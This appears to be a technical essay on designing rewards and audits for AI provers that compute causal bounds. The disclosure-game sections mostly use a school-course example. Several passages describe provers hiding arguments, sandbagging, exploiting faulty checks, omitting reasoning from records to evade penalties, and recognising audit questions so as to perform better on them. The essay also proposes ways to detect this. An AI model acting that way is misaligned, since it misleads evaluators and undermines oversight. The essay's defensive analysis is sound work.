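When disclosing evidence costs money, a sender with moderately good evidence may stay silent, even though the decision-maker will then think its case is weaker than the evidence shows. The sender expects the other side's evidence to correct part of this error on average, even if the other side is an opponent. This makes silence less harmful to the sender than it would be without the other side's evidence, so more senders stay silent.

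In one example, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and each sender has evidence with probability 80%. The evidence is conclusive 30% of the time and otherwise points to the right answer 70% of the time. Disclosing it reduces a sender's payoff by as much as a favourable shift of 36 percentage points in the decision-maker's belief would raise it. A single sender discloses both conclusive and inconclusive evidence in its favour. Two opposed senders disclose only conclusive evidence, and the decision-maker's average squared error rises from 0.1864 to 0.19. Without any evidence the error would be 0.25, so the harm from adding the second sender is small.

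When the cost is slightly higher, at 38 points, there is an equilibrium in which the decision-maker does as well with two senders as with one. Paying part of the senders' costs can therefore make the decision-maker worse off, while paying their full costs restores the benefit of a second sender.

Opponents who have the *same* evidence can discourage each other from disclosing it, even when disclosure is free. Suppose the machine's owner and a competitor each have a 50% chance of seeing the same test report. If both stay silent, the owner may be hiding a lifetime of 2 years, but the competitor is just as likely to be hiding one of 8. The buyer then expects 5 years instead of 4.25, so the owner of a 5-year machine no longer gains by showing the report. Kartik and colleagues prove that in such cases each opponent discloses strictly less than it would alone. This problem does not arise in Milgrom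 and Roberts' argument, because both parties are sure to have the evidence.

### One prover for each end

The rules below apply this theory to bounds. They are an extrapolation, not a published result.

When a decision would benefit a prover, the evaluator should use the end of the range that is unfavourable to that prover. The school should treat the effect as 0.4 when it decides how much to pay the company. If a rival company wants the school to drop the course because the course's effect is too small, the school should judge that request by the upper end.

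The evaluator should also assign each end to a prover who wants to move it inwards, so the company's model works on the lower end and the rival's on the upper end. A record rule pays neutral provers in the same way for either end, but here the provers' own interests add to the payment. In the earlier calculation, a prover who received 100 per unit of width stopped at a looseness of 0.02. If the company gains another 100 for each unit by which the lower end rises, its model continues until the looseness is 0.01. If the rival's model worked on the lower end instead and lost 50 per unit, it would stop at 0.04. If it lost 100 or more, it wouldn't work at all.

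Each prover also has a reason to search for witness models at the other's end, because these can defeat the other's challenges.

The evaluator should move an end of the interval only when it receives a valid certificate, and should not guess what a silent prover knows. In Kartik and colleagues' model, a second sender can discourage the first because the decision-maker draws conclusions from silence. If the evaluator follows the fixed rule above, the company's model gains the same amount from raising the lower end whatever the rival's model does.

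Provers of unequal ability can distort the result. If the company's model is much stronger than the rival's, the accepted interval may be [0.4, 1], which makes the course look better than the data justify. In *On Evidence in Games and Mechanism Design* (Dekel, 2016), a manager picks a project and can later hide bad news about it, while a challenger can hide good news. The manager picks the best project only if both are equally likely to have evidence. An evaluator can give both provers the same computing time, then have each work on the other's end of the interval and pay them enough to outweigh any preference for the other result.

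Each prover should also be able to submit without the other's consent. Lipman describes a team of two in which each member wants to look good. If either member can disclose the team's results alone, all the results are disclosed, but if both must agree, a member can block any result that makes them look bad. An operator who combines several models into one team and submits only what they all approve could lose valid arguments this way.

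### Where the comparison with sellers fails

Unlike the machine's owner, who knows how long it will last, no prover knows the effect of the course, and disclosure can at most narrow it to the identified set, [0.4, 0.7]. A buyer who assumes the worst about a silent seller is right in equilibrium, but a school that treats the effect as 0.4 may be wrong by as much as 0.3. If the course is worthwhile only when the effect is at least 0.5, the school will reject it, although the true effect could be 0.7. The company would like to prove that the effect is 0.7 but can't do so from the data. The argument that one of two opponents can always correct a wrong estimate therefore holds only for estimates outside the identified set.

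The theory also assumes that senders can't lie. For bounds, that assumption depends on the validity check, and a prover with a stake in the answer has an extra reason to exploit a faulty check.

The evaluator also can't tell a prover who has no certificate from one who is hiding a certificate. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being able to find the argument that raises the lower end to 0.4. Independently, there is a 50% chance that it would hide the argument to make the effect look small. Then only 18% of the models that stop at 0.1 are hiding the argument. If the evaluator fined every model that stopped there, 82% of the fines would fall on models that had submitted the best bound they could. If the chance of finding the argument were 90%, 82% of the models that stopped at 0.1 would be hiding it. This fits Rappoport's result that a receiver who expects more evidence should be more sceptical,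 but the evaluator may not know either probability.

Kartik and colleagues' results still support penalties for concealment, provided that the penalties apply to actual concealment. For instance, the evaluator could penalise the model for submitting only 0.1 if its recorded reasoning contains the argument for 0.4. But a model might learn to leave such arguments out of its recorded reasoning.

The evaluator can also run the same model again with a large reward for raising the lower end. If the model now certifies 0.4 in most attempts, after stopping at 0.1 every time before, it was probably either hiding the argument or not trying. If it still stops at 0.1, it may be unable to find a better argument, or its preference for a small effect may outweigh the reward.

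## Judging how loose the accepted bound still is and when to stop

An evaluator can measure how often provers stop too early by mixing in questions whose sharp bounds it can compute, even though it often can't tell whether a prover has stopped too early on a particular question. This measurement is the main test of any reward scheme for bounds.

### An audit with known answers

Suppose the evaluator has 800 real questions. It adds 200 that it has already solved by linear programming, puts them in the same format, offers the same rewards and doesn't tell the provers which ones they are.

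An evaluator could generate test questions the way Zhu and colleagues do. They draw a random model that satisfies the assumptions, work out what data it would produce, and find the sharp bound for those data. Because that model fits the data, the assumptions can't contradict them. The evaluator should give the provers exact shares instead of a sample, so that sampling error isn't confused with looseness. It should also leave out most questions on which a standard method is already sharp. When the instrument, treatment and outcome each have two values, the natural bounds are loose only if the data violate one of the four inequalities mentioned earlier, so on all other tables a prover could get a perfect score by simple arithmetic.

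For each answer, the evaluator records whether the interval contains the whole sharp bound, how loose each end is, how much computing time the prover used and what kind of argument the certificate contains. A valid bound counts as within 5% of sharp if its looseness is at most 5% of the sharp width. At the school, that allows a width of up to 0.315. If the sharp bound is a single number, only the exact answer would pass, so the evaluator can allow a looseness of 0.005 whenever the sharp width is below 0.1. Invalid intervals count as failures, however narrow.

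With 50 questions of each size, the results might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Values of the instrument and of the outcome | Types | Within 5% of sharp |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 16 | 49 of 50 |
| 5 and 5 | 800 | 44 of 50 |
| 8 and 8 | 16,384 | 37 of 50 |
| 10 and 10 | 102,400 | 30 of 50 |

Overall, 160 of the 200 bounds (80%) pass, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. An audit of only 50 questions would have a margin of about 11 points. The overall figure is misleading if the real questions are large, because the pass rate for the largest size is 60%, give or take 14 points. The earlier example with twenty districts and ten grades has about a thousand times as many types as that size.

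The evaluator can use the same questions to compare reward schemes. It trains one copy of a model with a width bonus and another with a record rule, then gives both the same computing time. Suppose only the record-rule copy gets within 5% on 30 questions, and only the width-bonus copy does on 12. If the copies were equally good, a split this uneven would occur in less than 1% of audits. The difference could still come from luck in training, so the evaluator should train several copies under each scheme before crediting the scheme.

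### Why a good score may not carry over

The evaluator can solve the audit questions by linear programming, but a prover can do the same on a laptop. A perfect score may therefore show only that the prover can call a solver, which won't help on questions with many more unknowns.

The comparison by Zhu and colleagues mentioned earlier shows how much this can matter. These are the average errors of all four methods they tested, over ten data sets for each kind of problem:

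| Method | Simple instrument problem (upper, lower) | Problem with an intermediate variable (upper, lower) |
|---|---|---|
| Duarte and colleagues' program | 0, 0 | 0.136, 0.171 |
| BCCE, a neural method from 2021 | 0.135, 0.087 | 0.056, 0.037 |
| NeuralPartialID, a neural method from 2024 | 0.105, 0.159 | 0.128, 0.099 |
| Zhu and colleagues' neural method | 0.020, 0.011 | 0.020, 0.021 |

The program that made no errors on the simple problem made the largest errors on the harder one, so an audit with only simple problems would have ranked it first. Its intervals were loose but valid, while the neural methods give estimates without certificates.

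An audit should therefore include some nonlinear questions. Zhu and colleagues could measure errors on the harder problem because they had derived its sharp bounds by hand. An evaluator can also build such questions from linear ones. Suppose two unconnected schools both have the table from the running example, and the evaluator picks one pupil at random from each and asks how likely the course is to help both. The answer is the product of two unknown shares. Each share can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7 regardless of the other, so the sharp bound is [0.16, 0.49].

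Provers may also recognise the audit. Generated questions tend to have tidy numbers and generic variable names, and a model that works harder on them will look better than it is. The evaluator can give another copy of the model 100 audit questions and 100 real ones and ask it to sort them. Guessing would get about 100 right, so a score above 114 or so means it can tell them apart. A low score is less informative, since the model might not try. The evaluator can also compare the computing time provers spend on audit questions and on real ones of similar size.

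The best way to disguise audit questions is to make them from real ones. If a real question has twenty districts and ten grades, the evaluator can keep three of the districts and merge the grades into pass and fail. The wording and data then come from the same source as the real question, but the linear programme has only 32 types. This prevents audit questions from being recognised, but they are still easier than the real ones.

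### What published comparisons have measured

No published experiment seems to have rewarded language models for sharp causal bounds. The closest work compares methods that don't respond to rewards.

In the largest of these comparisons, a bachelor's thesis titled *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, Maringgele (2025) ran bounding methods 188,000 times on simulated data. Each scenario had 2,000 random models, with 500 observations from each. In one scenario, a hidden variable affects both the treatment and the outcome, and there is no instrument. The sharp bound then always has width 1, as in the calculation for the uninvited pupils.

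| Method | Average width when the interval contains the effect | Intervals that miss the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval from a linear regression | 0.16 | 13.4% |
| Bounds that assume the hidden variable carries at most 0.1 bits of information | 0.65 | 20.5% |
| Range of effects in 30 fitted models | 0.66 | 4.05% |
| Sharp bounds | 1.00 | 0.05% |

Every method that gave narrower intervals than the sharp bound missed the effect more often. When the outcome could take any value between 0 and 1, the regression intervals shrank to an average width of 0.09 and missed the effect in 73% of runs.

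The method in the third row of the table fits 30 models from random starting points and reports the lowest and highest effects, so it approaches the sharp bound from the inside. Its intervals contained the simulated effect in 96% of runs but were about a third narrower than the sharp bound. For one model, which Maringgele sampled 2,000 times, the sharp bounds averaged [−0.336, 0.664] and this method's intervals averaged [−0.104, 0.488]. The simulated effect is only one of the values that fit the data, so an interval can contain it and still leave out many others. An evaluator has to compare answers with the whole sharp bound, or its audit will favour intervals that are too narrow.

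Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, trained a neural network that takes a data set and returns a distribution over possible answers. Each training example pairs a simulated data set with the true answer in the model behind it, so the network is trained to predict that answer and gets no reward for narrowness. In theory, the range of the distribution approaches the identified set as the data set grows. On systems with two binary variables and 400 observations, its intervals averaged 0.63 in width, the same as an older sampling method's, and took 25 milliseconds to compute instead of 1.5 seconds. With ten observations, they were narrower (0.70 against 0.92) and had 99% coverage. But Bellot and Dhir don't list the average sharp width next to these figures, so a reader can't tell how much of the 0.63 is looseness.

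Inequalities with known best constants can serve as audit questions too. For positive a and b, a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds with C = 1, but the largest possible C is 2, with equality when a = b. Marking answers only as right or wrong would treat a proof for C = 1.9 and a proof for C = 1 as equal failures, so the evaluator should record the constant the prover proves.

### When nobody has improved a bound for years

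Without a suitable audit, we can't conclude that a bound is nearly sharp just because nobody has improved it. Two mathematical records broken in August 2026 illustrate this.

Sphere packing asks what share of space equal balls can fill without overlapping. In 1978, Kabatianskii and Levenshtein showed that in d dimensions the share is at most about 2^(−0.5991d) when d is large. Nobody improved the constant 0.5991 for 48 years, until an internal OpenAI model raised it to 0.6044, according to OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*. In 1,000 dimensions, this change lowers the bound by a factor of about 40.

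The old upper bound never looked close to sharp when compared with a simple lower bound. If we add balls of the same size until no more fit, every point in space is less than two radii from the centre of some ball, so doubling all the radii would cover everything. Doubling multiplies each ball's volume by 2^d, so the original balls fill at least 2^(−d) of space. By this argument, the true exponent could be anywhere up to 1, and the new result removed only about 1.3% of the gap between 0.5991 and 1.

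The other record concerns binary codes, which are sets of strings of n zeros and ones that differ in many positions. If any two strings must differ in at least 30% of positions, the largest code has roughly 2^(Rn) strings for some R. By the formulas in MathWorld's *McEliece-Rodemich-Rumsey-Welch Bound*, R is at most 0.250 under the 1977 bound and at most about 0.248 under OpenAI's. Adding strings until no more fit shows that R is at least 0.119. Here too, the first improvement in 49 years closed just over 1% of the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

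The binary-code record lasted partly because the earlier method was too narrow. It attached a single vector to each string, while the new method attaches a space of vectors and includes the old one as a special case. Optimising within the old family would not have found the improvement. OpenAI also proved that the method behind its packing bound, developed independently by Gorbachev and by Cohn and Elkies, can't raise the exponent above 0.6044. This is a limit of the method, like the limit of 0.1 for certificates that use only the school's two pass rates, so failing to beat 0.6044 with this method would not be evidence that the bound is sharp.

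The search for dense packings stalled in a similar way. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), mathematicians specialised in regular arrangements called lattices and made only small gains for decades, until Klartag, an outsider, ended the stagnation.

Years without progress are also a poor measure of effort. OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten results in its collection would cost about $2,000. But the collection includes only successes, with no count of the problems on which the model failed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that AI's results in mathematics need a "denominator", and offers a fixed set of open problems as one. Without a denominator, the ten results show that old records can be beaten for little money, but not how many could be.

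### Comparing both sides of a gap

The distance between the best bounds from above and below is better evidence than age. *Optimization Constants in Mathematics* (2026), a public list that the mathematicians Damek Davis, Paata Ivanisvili and Terence Tao maintain, puts the two side by side. In April 2026 it included these:

| Constant | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound exceeds lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
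| Erdős minimum overlap constant | 0.379005 | 0.380876 | 0.5% |
| Densest packing of balls in four dimensions | 0.61685 | 0.64442 | 4.5% |
| Largest sofa that fits round a corner in a corridor of width 1 | 2.2195 | 2.37 | 6.8% |
| Growth rate of diagonal Ramsey numbers | 1.4142 | 3.7992 | 169% |

In four dimensions, then, nobody can lower the upper bound on the density by more than about 0.028, but we can't draw a similar conclusion from the Ramsey bounds.

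The gap between an upper and a lower bound is only the most that either can be loose by. The list also gives an upper bound of 2.2195 for the sofa, marked with an asterisk because it has had very little verification. If that proof is right, the best known sofa is optimal, even though the better-verified bounds leave room for one 6.8% larger. In dimensions 8 and 24, upper bounds on packing density came very close to the densities of two known arrangements, and mathematicians later proved both optimal. The small gap, rather than the age of the arrangements, had suggested that they were optimal.

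Some records are also still improving. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* (November 2026) improved several, with certificates anyone can check.

A lack of progress can still be informative if the evaluator knows how often its provers tighten a bound that can be tightened. The evaluator can get this rate from the audit. In the example above, 40 of the 200 bounds were loose by more than 5%. Suppose the provers get ten more hours and bring 30 of these within 5%. Of the 170 bounds they do not improve, 10, or about 6%, are still loose by more than 5%.

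Now suppose that 200 real questions are harder. After the first round 100 bounds are loose, and ten more hours fix only 25 of them. Of the 175 bounds that weren't improved, 75 (43%) are loose. The evaluator sees 30 improvements in the first case and 25 in the second. It can't tell from these counts that an unimproved bound is about seven times as likely to be loose in the second case.

### Three reasons to stop

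The evaluator can stop when the remaining looseness is small enough, when the interval is narrow enough or when further narrowing can't change a decision. It should choose a rule before the first submission arrives, because otherwise it could stop as soon as the interval supports the decision it prefers.

The evaluator can set a looseness target and check it by comparing the valid interval with the inner interval. Suppose each end must be within 0.05 of sharp. With witness models at 0.4 and 0.7, the bound [0.1, 0.7] could still be loose by 0.3 at the lower end, so the search continues. The bound [0.4, 0.7] matches the witnesses at both ends, so the search can stop. If the provers never find good witnesses, a sharp bound may never pass this test.

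A width target is easier to apply, but it may be impossible to reach. If the evaluator wants a width of 0.2, no prover at the school can deliver it, since the sharp width is 0.3. The evaluator can tell this from the two witness models even while the accepted bound is still [0.1, 0.7], because every valid interval must contain both models' effects. The evaluator should then stop paying for arguments and look for new data or defensible new assumptions.

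The best rule, where it applies, is to look at the decision. The course is worth its cost only if its effect is at least 0.3, so, as noted earlier, [0.4, 0.7] settles the decision and [0.1, 0.7] doesn't. With [0.1, 0.7] accepted and witness models at 0.4 and 0.7, the right action depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | What the evaluator knows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Every possible effect is above it | Stop and adopt the course |
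| 0.3 | Both witnesses are above it, but the valid interval extends below it | Pay for a higher lower end, or for a witness below 0.3 |
| 0.5 | The witnesses are on opposite sides of it | Stop, because no valid bound can settle the decision |

More searching is justified only if the cut-off is between 0.1 and 0.4. The evaluator can also ignore the upper end, since lowering it couldn't change the decision.

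If the shares come from a sample, then before acting on the final interval, the evaluator should recompute it and its margin from data the provers haven't seen.

When none of these conditions is met and the money is running out, the audit can help estimate what another round is worth. In the example, ten more hours improved 30 of the 200 bounds, or 15%. If settling the decision is worth 50 and ten hours cost 10, another round on a similar question is worth at most 0.15 × 50 = 7.5, even if every improvement settled the decision. This is less than the round would cost, so the evaluator should stop and report the question as unresolved.

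### What the final report should contain

An interval on its own hides the difference between a bound that nobody can improve and one that nobody has improved yet. Here is how the evaluator could report two stages of work on the school's question, with invented figures for the effort and the challenges:

| | Search stopped early | Search completed |
|---|---|---|
| Valid interval | [0.1, 0.7] | [0.4, 0.7] |
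| Inner interval | [0.5, 0.6] | [0.4, 0.7] |
| Possible looseness | Up to 0.4 at the lower end and 0.1 at the upper end | None |
| Assumptions | The lottery is fair, and invitations affect results only through the course | The same |
| Witness that fits all assumptions and data | Yes | Yes |
| Search effort | 20 hours, copies of one model | 60 hours, models from three developers |
| Audit score on similar questions | 30 of 50 within 5% | 49 of 50 within 5% |
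| Failed challenges | Two claims that the lower end can rise by 0.2, both unresolved | One claim that the lower end can rise by 0.05, refuted by the witness at 0.4 |
| Decision at a cut-off of 0.3 | Open | The course is worth its cost |
| Reason for stopping | Budget spent | Decision settled |

The entry for failed challenges has to distinguish refuted claims from unresolved ones, because only a refutation limits how loose the bound can be. The entry for effort should list the hours, the models and the certificate formats, since copies of one model tend to miss the same arguments.

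Duarte and colleagues point out that sharp bounds let a reader immediately reject any claim outside them, while anyone who makes a more precise claim inside them has to justify it with further assumptions or data. When the search has stopped early, some values may be neither ruled out nor proved possible. From the report in the middle column, a reader can reject an effect of 0.05. An effect of 0.55 is possible, because in a linear problem like this one every value between two witnesses also fits the data. An effect of 0.25 is still undecided, and a better argument might exclude it.
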